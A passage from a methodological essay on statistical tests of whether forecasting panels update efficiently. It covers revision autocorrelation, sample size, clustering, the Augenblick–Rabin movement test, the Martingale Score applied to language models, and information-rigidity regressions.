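In the invented panel, the correction turns a measured zero into 18.75/62.5 = 0.3, the correct value. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of s², and it becomes unstable when noise makes up most of the revisions, because the denominator is then close to zero.

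Another way to avoid the noise is to compare each revision with the revision two periods earlier, which shares no error with it. *Here Is the News* (Boero, Smith and Wallis, 2008) applied this test to the Bank of England's quarterly survey of outside forecasters. Pooled across individuals, successive revisions of inflation forecasts were strongly negatively correlated, but revisions two quarters apart were not significantly correlated. In the survey average, the negative correlation between successive revisions was smaller and not significant. Noise in individual answers would produce this pattern, and Boero and colleagues concluded that the inflation forecasts were weakly efficient.

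Skipping a wave makes the test less sensitive. If 30% of each revision carries over to the next, only 9% carries over to the one after. A question asked in four waves also supplies just one pair of revisions to compare. For panels that are asked only a few times, a retest and the correction work better.

All of this assumes that errors are independent from wave to wave, but many persist. Someone who misreads a question in one wave may misread it the same way in the next. In the model of Franses and colleagues, a forecaster who relies purely on intuition has a slope of (ρ − 1)/2, where ρ is the correlation between her intuition at one date and the next. With ρ at 0.8, the slope is only −0.1. As ρ approaches 1, her intuition approaches a random walk, in which each step is unrelated to the last, and the slope approaches zero. So a panel whose forecasts contain no information can pass the test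 if its intuition is persistent enough.

### How many pairs the test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, in *A Power Primer* (1992), tabulated the sample sizes needed for 80% power in eight common tests, including the test for a correlation. A good approximation for a correlation c is

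n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + c)/(1 − c)]

The figure 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84, which sets the power at 80%. For a correlation of 0.3, z is 0.31 and n is about 85. A correlation of 0.5 needs about 29 pairs and a correlation of 0.1 about 780.

A question asked in W waves gives W − 1 revisions and W − 2 pairs of successive revisions, so four waves give two pairs, and 85 pairs would take 87 waves. The slopes in the table above suggest that 0.3 is a realistic size for slow absorption in a panel average. A test on a single AI question with a handful of waves has almost no chance of detecting a slope that size, so a result of "no significant autocorrelation" from such a test is uninformative.

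### Why more respondents add little

A panel of 264 matched experts doesn't fully solve this problem. Each expert supplies her own pairs of revisions, but shared news makes the revisions of different experts correlated. When a striking new model comes out between two waves, most experts move their forecasts in the same direction, so many of the 264 revisions reflect the same event.

The cost is easiest to see for the panel's average revision. If any two experts' revisions in a wave have a correlation of ρ, then N experts give as precise an average as

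N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 264 experts and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, this is 264/27.3, or about ten. A panel of 2,640 would also be worth about ten, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. The researcher can estimate ρ by comparing how much individuals and the average move. If one expert's revision is typically ten points and the average of a large panel typically moves by three, ρ is about (3/10)², or 0.09. He needs several waves or questions to estimate it this way.

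The loss can be smaller for the slope. The slope is calculated from the products of each expert's successive revisions, so the loss depends on how correlated those products are across experts. If the news in one wave is unrelated to the news in the next, that correlation is roughly the square of ρ. Revisions correlated at 0.1 then give products correlated at 0.01, and 264 experts provide about as much information as 73 independent ones. If revisions are correlated at 0.32, the products are correlated at 0.1, and the panel is again equivalent to about ten independent experts.

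However, the extra precision in the milder case comes from experts' separate movements, so it helps show whether individuals overcorrect their own errors or are slow to use their private information. Testing whether the panel as a whole is slow to absorb shared news requires shared movements, and each question has only one of those per wave. Adding experts makes each shared movement easier to measure but doesn't create new ones.

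### Clustering by wave

Ordinary formulas treat every answer as separate evidence, so their standard errors are far too small when forecasters respond to the same news. The standard remedy is to cluster by wave, treating all revisions made between the same two dates as one group and estimating the slope's uncertainty from how much the groups differ. Dovern and Weisser instead modelled the correlations directly. Their model lets revisions made in the same month be correlated between forecasters, and between forecasts for this year and next year, but revisions made in different months must be uncorrelated if the forecasts are efficient.

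Clustering works well with dozens of groups, but AI panels have only a few. If efficient revisions are as likely to be up as down, the researcher can instead flip the sign of every revision in a wave and recompute the slope. Repeating this for every combination of waves shows how often the flipped data give a slope at least as large as the real one. Four waves give three revisions, and the products of consecutive revisions have only four distinct sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. With six waves it is 1/16, and with seven it is 1/32. By this method, a positive slope cannot be significant at the 5% level with fewer than seven waves, however many experts the panel has. The method also assumes symmetric revisions, but forecasts of rare events often have many small falls and an occasional large rise.

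Unusual revisions can also distort ordinary regressions. Clements and Taylor (2001), in *Robust Evaluation of Fixed-Event Forecast Rationality*, showed that when forecasters lose credibility by making large changes, their revisions are unlikely to follow a bell curve. Some forecasts by four British institutions passed or failed the rationality test depending on whether it allowed for this. A researcher should at least check whether the slope stays similar without the one or two largest revisions.

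### Pooling questions and what it costs

Clements handles short series by pooling forecasts of different events in one regression, so that each event contributes its few pairs to a shared estimate of the slope. If a panel asks 30 questions in four waves, the regression uses 60 pairs instead of the two available for each question. Pooling also replaces 30 tests with one. Thirty separate tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 1.5 false alarms on average even if every forecast were efficient, a problem that a UCLA seminar on statistical power calls alpha inflation.

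Before pooling, the researcher should divide each question's revisions by their typical size, so that a question on which experts move by 20 points at a time doesn't dominate the result over one on which they move by two. "Up" doesn't have to mean more AI progress on every question, because rewording a question to ask for the opposite event reverses both revisions in a pair and leaves their product unchanged. The intercept does depend on the direction, so the researcher should make all the questions point the same way before testing the average revision.

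The same news can affect forecasts on several pooled questions, just as it can affect the forecasts of several experts. Bakhshi and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts inflation one year and two years ahead. If the exchange rate falls, she raises both forecasts, and the two revisions are correlated even though she is rational.

Their data show how much this can matter. They took the average monthly forecasts of about 70 fund managers for British inflation in each December from 1994 to 2000, and regressed each revision on the previous two. Testing the years separately gave mixed results, with significant negative slopes in 1994 and 1996. When they pooled the years and treated all revisions as independent, they rejected efficiency decisively. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the forecasts were efficient, was 0.00 to two decimal places. When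 they allowed for the correlation between revisions made in the same month, it rose to 0.17, too high to reject efficiency. The estimated slopes stayed at −0.06 and −0.13, but their standard errors rose from 0.09 to 0.13. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the pooled data contained about half as much information about the slopes as the first pooled test implied.

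Forecasts on different AI questions may respond to the same news more than forecasts of inflation in different years do. The formula for experts also applies to questions. If the products of revisions on any two of the 30 questions have a correlation of 0.1, the 30 questions are worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.1) = 7.7 independent ones, and two pairs of revisions per question are worth about 15 independent pairs instead of 60. More questions would raise this to at most 20. Even with unlimited questions, reaching 85 would take nine successive pairs per question, or 11 waves. Adding a fifth question about coding benchmarks will help much less than adding one about something that responds to different news, such as electricity demand or copyright law.

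Pooling also assumes one slope for all the questions. Suppose experts are slow to update on labour markets, with a slope of 0.3, and overreact on benchmarks, with a slope of −0.3. With equal numbers of each, the pooled slope is about zero, which hides both errors. Conversely, as Bakhshi and colleagues point out, rejecting efficiency on pooled data may hide some events that people forecast efficiently. Researchers can estimate separate slopes for a few groups of questions, provided they choose the groups before seeing the revisions. Each group then has fewer pairs, so each estimate is less certain than the pooled one.

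## Comparing changes of mind with certainty gained

The slope test compares one revision with the next, so it needs at least three waves. Another test needs only two waves and compares how much people changed their minds with how much more certain they became. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the journal version of Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 paper, starts from the idea that learning should, on average, make a rational person more certain.

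In their example, Abigail puts the Republicans' chance of winning the next US presidential election at 35%, then at 54%, 78% and 44%. After three large changes of mind, she is about as unsure as when she began. This can happen to a rational person when the news is contradictory. But if it happens to Abigail on question after question, she is probably reading too much into each piece of news.

### Measuring movement and certainty

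Belief movement, m, is the sum of the squared changes in a stated probability. Abigail's changes of 19, 24 and −34 points give 0.0361 + 0.0576 + 0.1156 = 0.2093.

Abigail's uncertainty at any date is p(1 − p), the variance of an outcome that counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction, r, is the uncertainty at the first date minus the uncertainty at the last. Abigail's uncertainty goes from 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 to 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464, so r is −0.0189 and she has become slightly less certain. Her excess movement, m − r, is 0.2282.

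For a single revision from p₁ to p₂, excess movement simplifies:

m − r = (p₂ − p₁)² − p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

= 2p₁² − 2p₁p₂ − p₁ + p₂

= (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂)

When the forecaster states p₁, the factor 2p₁ − 1 is known. The other factor, p₁ − p₂, is her next revision with its sign reversed, which averages zero by the martingale property. Because the first factor is known, the product also averages zero. The excess movement over several waves is the sum of these products, so it averages zero too, whatever kind of news arrives and in whatever order.

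Other measures of movement would also work if paired with a matching measure of uncertainty, but the sum of the absolute changes would not. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person's changes of mind could add up to any total if there were enough tiny ones.

### Two coins

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the equality with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and states the probability that both land heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16.

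| Tosses | Her probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| **Average** | | **3/16** |

She always ends up certain, so her uncertainty reduction is 3/16 in every row. Movement doesn't equal 3/16 in any single row, but on average it does. One person's record on one question is therefore weak evidence, and the researcher has to average over many such records.

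### Why the test needs no outcome

The equality already holds after the first toss. Movement is 1/16 whichever side comes up. Uncertainty rises to 4/16 after heads and falls to zero after tails, so it averages 2/16, which is 1/16 less than at the start. The researcher doesn't need to know the result of the second toss, because the calculation uses only the two stated probabilities.

This comparison suits questions that resolve late. If experts estimate in 2026 and again in 2027 how likely an event is to happen by 2040, a researcher can test their revisions in 2027. Calibration, the usual check on probabilities, would have to wait until 2040. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time.

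A calibration check can also miss swings that the movement test would detect. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence. She interprets that piece correctly, so her probabilities are well calibrated at every date, but they swing back and forth indefinitely and she never becomes any surer.

Long gaps between survey waves do not invalidate the test. If a panelist changes her mind five times between two surveys, the researcher sees one combined change, and the equality still holds for it. A panelist who missed some news also passes, because the equality holds for whatever information she did receive.

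The movement test ignores outcomes, so a forecaster can pass it with badly mistaken beliefs if she revises them consistently. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who updated correctly but started at 60% when the right starting point was 50%. With 100 simulated records, the test rejected rational updating 6% of the time, barely more than its 5% false-alarm rate.

A single record fails the test only if it is extremely volatile. For a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and follows a question until it resolves, the chance that total movement exceeds 2.07 is at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin believe the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, but reaching even that would take 131 ten-point revisions. A single record cannot fail for moving too little, because a rational forecaster may approach certainty in tiny steps.

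With many records, the researcher calculates m − r for every revision, takes the average and divides it by its standard error. He can also divide average movement by average uncertainty reduction. Rational forecasters should have a ratio near 1, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than the certainty gained would justify. The ratio is meaningless if the panel gained almost no certainty or lost some, which can easily happen on questions that are still open. He should then report only the difference.

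### What forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market did

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sources of probabilities:

| Source of the probabilities | Events | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteer forecasters, 2011–2014 | 291 geopolitical events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website, 2006–2010 | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a British betting exchange, 2006–2014 | 286,257 sporting events | 1.05 |

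The volunteers are the closest of these to an expert panel. The organisers recruited them through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, encouraged them to keep their forecasts up to date, and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. On average, uncertainty fell by 0.0683 per revision, and movement exceeded that reduction by 0.0137, about four standard errors from zero. Movement was excessive for 64% of the forecasters.

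These figures count the outcome as each forecaster's last answer. Without the outcome, the ratio rises to 1.32. That is the more relevant comparison for a panel answering questions about 2040, because those outcomes aren't known yet.

Excess movement also looked like a stable personal trait. Forecasters' excess in the first half of a year correlated at 0.23 with their excess in the second half, and at 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average.

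Answer noise could explain some of this, because it adds movement without adding certainty. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that noise alone would produce the 20% excess only if answers near 50% had a typical error of 13 points, which they considered implausible. But an error that large may be plausible. If 40% of the variance in people's answers is noise, as de Bresser's Dutch retests suggest, and answers typically differ from the average by 20 points, the typical error is 12.6 points. Forecasters who follow world events may be more consistent than a cross-section of the Dutch public estimating their own survival, but nobody retested them. The stability of the trait doesn't rule out noise either, since people who answer carelessly in one half of the year are likely to do so in the other.

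FanGraphs estimates a team's chance of winning after every play from the results of similar situations in roughly the previous ten years. Its probabilities moved 7% too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the game may have changed since then, or that the algorithm groups situations too coarsely. So even a mechanical forecaster can fail the test if it relies on outdated data.

Betfair's prices were close to balance, with a ratio of 1.05 that fell to 1.01 when trades smaller than 1% of the average size were removed. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the individual forecasters' excess may partly cancel when many people trade against each other. However, the market covered sport and the forecasters covered geopolitics, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

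### Weak news and strong news

Two common psychological causes of excess movement are overreaction (treating evidence as stronger than it is) and base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to prior beliefs). Small errors can have large effects. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a person gave her previous belief 85% of its proper weight at each step, and her beliefs moved 66% too much. People who underreact, or give too much weight to their prior beliefs, usually move too little.

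*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023) reports that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. The study adapted a classic experiment in which the experimenter draws a chip from one of two bags that hold opposite mixes of two colours, and the participant says which bag it probably came from. The simplest version had 500 participants and 16 strengths of evidence. Each participant began with two equally likely possibilities and received one signal. If the signal is right 70% of the time, the possibility it favours has a 70% chance of being true.

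Participants overreacted to signals that were right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to signals that were right at least two thirds of the time, with the switch at about 64%. The fitted curve implies that the average person treats a signal that is right 51% of the time as if it were right 52% of the time, almost doubling its strength, and treats a 90% signal as if it were an 83% one. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but a survey of more than 500 experimental conditions included none with a signal that was right less than 60% of the time.

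Participants who scored lower on a reasoning test showed both errors more strongly, and everyone showed them less with practice. Experts may therefore do better, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

Augenblick and colleagues then used the movement test to look for the same pattern in real markets, where nobody knows the correct probability. They used the time left until the outcome as a stand-in for the strength of news, because today's news is weak evidence of where the S&P 500 share index will stand in three months but strong evidence of where it will stand tomorrow. They analysed more than 4 million daily option prices on the index and more than 5 million sports bets. Far from the outcome, option prices moved back and forth without a matching fall in uncertainty. In the last two weeks before an option expired, movement was equal to or less than the fall in uncertainty. Sports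 bets showed the same broad pattern. Option prices also reflect attitudes to risk, so they measure belief imperfectly, but the agreement between the laboratory and two markets makes the pattern fairly convincing.

Surveys of economic forecasters support the same conclusion. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that overreaction is more common at long horizons and underreaction at short ones. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that people given the same information underreacted when judging which underlying state the world was in but overreacted when revising forecasts. In the model in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people who overlook one feature of their situation overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but this pattern can fail when they overlook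 several.

This suggests that AI panels' forecasts for 2040 should show more excess movement than their forecasts for the end of next year, since one new model is weak evidence about society in 2040. A researcher who pools the two horizons could find no excess because the errors cancel. LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems has deadlines in 2027, 2030 and 2040, so it would allow the comparison on a single subject.

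### Drift toward 50% and away from it

The formula (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂) is positive when a forecast moves toward 50% and negative when it moves away. For a panel that drifts steadily in one direction, the sign therefore depends on where the drift started. Suppose a panelist raises her forecast by ten points in each of four waves:

| Revision | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
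| 35% → 45% | 0.01 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| 45% → 55% | 0.01 | 0 | +0.01 |
| 55% → 65% | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 65% → 75% | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| **Total** | **0.04** | **0.04** | **0** |

Her revisions are perfectly predictable, yet her total excess is zero. A researcher might have concluded that she overreacted if the survey had ended when her forecast was 55%, or that she underreacted if it had begun at that point.

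When a forecast drifts slowly, the revisions themselves add little to the excess. The panelist from the previous section whose forecasts were 20%, 22%, 25%, 29%, 31% and 32% has a total movement of 0.0034. Her uncertainty rose by 0.0576 as she moved closer to 50%, and that rise makes up 94% of her excess of 0.061.

To tell drift from overreaction, the researcher can calculate the excess separately for revisions that start below 50% and those that start above it. Overreaction should make the excess positive in both groups, while a general upward drift makes it positive in the first and negative in the second. Revisions that start at exactly 50% add nothing to the excess, because 2p₁ − 1 is then zero.

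He should also test whether the average revision is zero. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated 100 records of forecasters who began at 60% instead of 50%, this simpler test detected the error 52% of the time and the movement test 6%. When forecasters overreacted, the movement test detected it 62% of the time and the average-revision test 3%. The movement test also outperformed tests of revision autocorrelation in that case. Each simulated record contained 100 pieces of evidence, far more than any AI panel will have waves, so these rates don't show how well the tests would work on a real panel.

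Excess movement, like the slope but unlike the average revision, stays the same when a researcher replaces an event with its opposite. The move from 35% to 45% becomes one from 65% to 55%, and the excess is still +0.03.

Experts can fail the test without being careless. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites a result by Molavi (2025) that almost any pattern of beliefs is consistent with people updating correctly from a model of the world that may be wrong, so long as they don't come to believe things they had completely ruled out. For example, an expert who assumed that AI progress would soon slow down might interpret every new result correctly under that assumption and still revise upward year after year. Failing the test would show that someone with a better model could have predicted her revisions.

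### How noise gets into the count

Independent errors with standard deviation σ add 2σ² to the average squared revision, as they do in the slope test. They also lower measured uncertainty by σ² at both dates, but these reductions cancel in r. The errors therefore add 2σ² to the excess at every step.

If panelists' answers are off by five points, the errors add 2σ² = 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to movement. If their beliefs also typically change by five points between waves, the real changes add 0.05² = 0.0025, so two thirds of the measured movement is noise.

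Augenblick and Rabin found smaller effects in their simulations. Noise raised the ratio by only 8% when errors were about five points, meaning that 95% of the answers given at a belief of 50% fell within a 20-point band. But their simulated forecasters received 20 fairly strong signals and then learned the outcome, so real learning outweighed the noise. Experts answering a question about 2040 learn much less between waves. Rounding has smaller and more erratic effects. In the same simulation, rounding to the nearest 5% left the ratio almost unchanged, and to the nearest 10% raised it by about 9%.

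With an estimate of σ from a retest, the researcher can subtract 2σ² from the average excess. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out a correction that needs no retest. It uses the average product of successive revisions, which is −σ² for rational forecasters, so multiplying it by −2 gives 2σ². In their 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent with noisy answers, the excess was 0.0241 per step before correction, which would have counted as clear overreaction, and −0.0013 after it, which was indistinguishable from zero.

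The correction needs three waves and assumes that the negative products come entirely from noise. If experts overreact to news and then reverse the change in the next wave, the correction removes part of their genuine excess, so a retest is safer where a panel can run one.

### How many revisions the test needs

Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when total movement across all records is at least 3. Having many revisions is not enough, because an ordinary significance test can be unreliable when the revisions are very small.

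The panelist from earlier who believes in a constant 5% yearly chance of arrival shows why. Over four quiet years her forecast falls from 50.3% to 39.3%, giving a total movement of 0.003 and a shortfall of 0.008. If the capability then arrived, her jump to 100% would add an excess of 0.13, enough to cancel about 15 such shortfalls. Suppose the panel asks ten questions like this about unrelated capabilities. There is a 14% chance that none of the ten arrives in four years. All ten records would then show the same small shortfall, and the researcher would wrongly conclude from their consistency that the panelist was irrational. He should not have run the test, because total movement across the ten records was only 0.03.

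The threshold comes from simulating more than 300,000 combinations of rational revisions. When total movement was at least 3, the false-alarm rate stayed below 10% in 97% of the combinations, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

Reaching a total movement of 3 takes 1,200 revisions of five points or 300 revisions of ten points. A panel of 264 matched experts whose revisions are typically five points would reach 1.3 on one question after three waves and 3.3 after six. Noise makes the threshold look easier to reach than it is. With errors of five points, 400 revisions would produce a recorded movement of 3, but only 1 of that would come from real changes of mind.

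The rule also assumes that the records are independent, so the researcher has to allow for shared news in the standard errors, as he does for the slope. Augenblick and Rabin clustered their standard errors by forecaster and by event, which was feasible with 291 events. An AI panel with 30 questions and four waves has far fewer groups to cluster by.

### Ratings and other quantities

The rating of AI's impact in 2040 is an average over several levels. A researcher who has only a series of these averages can't apply the movement test, because judging whether an average has moved too much requires some idea of how far the outcome could lie from it.

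Augenblick and Rabin imagine a forecaster whose expected value bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the outcome can only be 0 or 1, a rational person would almost never do this. But if the outcome can be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, she might have a 99.9% chance of moving up to 0.99 each time she is at 0.01, and about a 0.1% chance of falling to −1,000, which makes her expected revision zero. At 0.99, she might have the same chances of moving down to 0.01 or jumping to 1,000. She would then complete all hundred bounces about 91% of the time.

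The test works for a yes-or-no event because the probability itself determines the variance. For other quantities, the researcher has to collect the variance separately, and the average squared change in the expected value should equal the average fall in variance. A researcher who knows only the lowest and highest possible outcomes can still set a loose upper limit on total squared movement. For example, if a panelist expects AI to assist in 18% of work hours, the total squared movement until the answer is known should average at most 18 × (100 − 18) = 1,476 squared points, which would allow nearly 15 revisions of ten points.

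Questions that ask for a probability on each level avoid the problem. Suppose a panelist puts 20%, 50% and 30% on low, medium and high impact, and a year later 10%, 50% and 40%. Augenblick and Rabin's version for many outcomes adds up movement and uncertainty over the levels:

- Movement is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02.
- Uncertainty falls from 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.62 to 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.58, a reduction of 0.04.

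Her excess is −0.02, which again means little for one person. This version ignores the order of the levels, so moving ten points from low to high counts the same as moving them from low to medium. The order counts if the researcher scores the levels 1, 2 and 3 and uses the average and variance of her forecast instead. Her average rises from 2.1 to 2.3, a movement of 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance falls from 0.49 to 0.41, so the excess is −0.04. LEAP's impact question supports both calculations.

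### The Martingale Score

A newer test replaces the fixed reference point of 50% with a regression. In He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, the change in a belief depends on the belief before the change:

p₂ − p₁ = a + M·p₁ + e

Here M is the Martingale Score, a is the intercept and e is the error. Rational updating gives M = 0. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to move away from the extremes, as they do when people overreact.

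The score and excess movement are closely related, with opposite signs, but drift affects them differently. If every panelist raises her forecast by ten points, whatever it was before, M is zero and all of the drift appears in the intercept. A researcher studying panel drift should therefore report both, because the score alone would not show it.

He and colleagues designed the score for language models. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A separate model read each reasoning step and rated how strongly it supported the claim. The instructions varied, and some encouraged the six models to question their first view.

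When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction. The average was 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. At 0.037, a belief of 80% rises by 2.2 points more per step than a belief of 20%, and this difference can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average score only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

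Forecasts with higher absolute scores tended to be less accurate, which supports using the score where no outcomes exist yet. The link did not appear for the decisions on papers. He and colleagues attribute this to the inconsistency of human reviewers, but forecasting is still the only subject in which they confirmed the link.

Noise also lowers the Martingale Score, because someone whose answer is too high by chance will probably give a lower one next time. For a rational panel, the score will be about −σ²/(V + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance and V is the variance of true beliefs across panelists. In the invented panel, with a noise variance of 18.75 squared points and a belief variance of 400, that gives −0.045. This is as large as the average effect He and colleagues found in forecasting, but in the opposite direction. Independent noise can't explain their positive scores and probably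 made them smaller.

Akke and colleagues remove the bias by relating each revision to the belief stated one wave earlier, whose error is not part of that revision. Their corrected scores for five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were negative, and corrected excess movement was positive. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments in rounds and saw the results of each round before the next. They overreacted to those results in every round, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. The models that became entrenched received no new results while they reasoned, so the two findings are compatible.

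## Why a panel average can drift when each expert is rational

In the studies that Franses and colleagues collected, averages of forecasters had positive slopes while individuals' slopes were near zero. A panel average can move predictably in one direction even when every member makes the best possible use of her own information, so the positive slopes don't necessarily mean that the groups were slow to absorb news.

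### Private signals

Suppose a panel forecasts x, the difference in percentage points between productivity growth in 2040 and the figure everyone now expects. At the start, the experts think x is zero on average, with a variance of 1. In each wave, every expert receives one private signal, which equals x plus a normally distributed error with a variance of 1. The errors are independent across experts and waves, and no expert sees another's signals or forecasts.

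After one signal, an expert's best forecast is half of it, because the signal and her starting expectation of zero are equally reliable. After two signals she has three equally reliable pieces of information, so her forecast is a third of the sum of the signals. After n signals it is their sum divided by n + 1. If Fₙ is that forecast and sₙ₊₁ is her next signal, her next revision is

Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ = (sₙ₊₁ − Fₙ) / (n + 2)

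Her best guess of the next signal is Fₙ, so she expects to revise by zero. Her forecasts are efficient.

In the average of a large panel, the errors cancel and each wave's signals average x. The panel average after n waves is therefore nx/(n + 1), which gives x/2, then 2x/3, then 3x/4. If x is 1.2, the forecasts might look like this:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A's signal | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
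| Expert A's forecast | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Expert B's signal | 0.4 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Expert B's forecast | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average forecast of a large panel | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The two experts' forecasts go up and down, but the panel average only rises. Each expert halves her first signal because it may be largely error. Averaging the forecasts removes the errors, but after one wave the average is still only halfway to x. Each expert sees only her own signal, so she can't use the combined signals, which would be enough to work out x almost exactly.

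An outsider who sees only the averages can predict the next one, because the second revision is a third of the first and the third is half of the second. This predictability comes entirely from averaging. Across many such questions, the slope of the second revision on the first is (1/3)(N − 1)/(N + 1) for a panel of N experts. The slope is zero for one expert, 0.11 for two, 0.27 for ten and 0.33 for a hundred.

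Weaker signals make the drift longer and steadier. If the errors have a variance of 9 instead of 1, the average moves to 0.10x, then 0.18x, then 0.25x, and each revision is more than 80% as large as the one before. News about society in 2040 is probably a weak signal, so an AI panel could drift for many waves without anyone making a mistake.

The explanation depends on experts having private information. If they all saw the same signal each wave, they would all give the same forecast, and the panel average would be as unpredictable as any one expert's forecast. A researcher can look for signs of private information by counting how many experts revise in each direction. In the example, with x at 1.2, about 70% of experts revise upward in the second wave and 30% downward.

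### Regressing errors on average revisions

Economists usually look for this kind of drift by asking whether a revision of the average forecast predicts the average's eventual error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used the regression

x − Fₜ = c + β(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + eₜ

where Fₜ is now the average forecast at wave t, c is the intercept and eₜ is the error of the regression. If all forecasters are rational and have the same full information, β is zero. A positive β means that after an upward revision the outcome tends to be higher still, so the average moved too little.

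The size of β can be interpreted in two ways. Under noisy information, every forecaster updates in each wave but gives her latest signal a weight G below 1 because it is unreliable. Each revision of the average then closes a share G of the gap to the truth and leaves 1 − G, so β = (1 − G)/G. In the example above, G is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in successive waves, so β is 1, 2 and 3. Under sticky information, a share λ of forecasters learn nothing new in a given wave and the rest learn everything, so β = λ/(1 − λ).

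The 2010 working paper behind the article estimated β for US inflation at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, using the average answers to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to 2010. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation was on average 1.23 points higher than the new forecast. This implies that forecasters gave new information a weight of about 0.45 if the information was noisy, or that they updated every six to seven months if it reached them slowly.

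Coibion and Gorodnichenko also tested whether other data predicted the forecast errors. Past inflation, interest rates, oil price changes and unemployment each did on its own, but only unemployment still did once the regression included the forecast revision. The delay also shrank in recessions and was small just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when forecasters everywhere were looking at the same event. A panel average should likewise respond faster to a famous AI release than to evidence scattered across many workplaces.

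A positive β has other possible causes. For example, forecasters who revise slowly to protect their reputations produce the same equation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar results for academics, banks, other businesses and consumers, and in inflation expectations drawn from financial markets. Since consumers have no forecasting reputation to protect, reputation is unlikely to be the main cause.

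Forecasters may also interpret the same data through different models. Coibion and Gorodnichenko objected that some forecasters would then be consistently more accurate than others, whereas earlier research had found that the best forecaster in one period was no more likely than others to be the best in the next. Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, did find lasting differences in accuracy among 50 members of the same US survey, but the evidence became much weaker after he corrected each person's forecasts for inefficient use of information. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also expected differences between models to matter more in forecasts more than a year ahead. For questions about 2040, then, disagreement about how AI affects an economy may matter as much as private information.

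The estimate may not apply to other periods either. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a post about a working paper written with the economist Roman Frydman, examines whether the regression's coefficients stayed constant between 1970 and 2021 and concludes that forecasters did not make the same errors throughout. So a researcher shouldn't use 1.23 as the normal amount of drift for an AI panel.

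### The same comparison without outcomes

The regression needs known outcomes, which a panel forecasting 2040 does not yet have. In *Information Rigidities*, Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014) instead regressed each forecast revision on the previous one, for both average and individual forecasts. They used 188,639 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries and measured revisions over three months.

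The slope was 0.40 for the averages and 0.20 for individuals. In separate estimates for each country, the average had the higher slope in 29 of 31. If private information were the only cause of the slope in the averages, the individual slope would have been zero, so individual forecasters also seem to have been too slow to revise in response to their own information.

Dovern and colleagues also tested the slow-information explanation directly by counting how many forecasters changed their numbers. Between 80% and 90% did so at least once in three months, whereas the averages had implied that only about half did. Most forecasters were updating, but cautiously, which fits noisy information better than slow information.

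### Individuals who overreact

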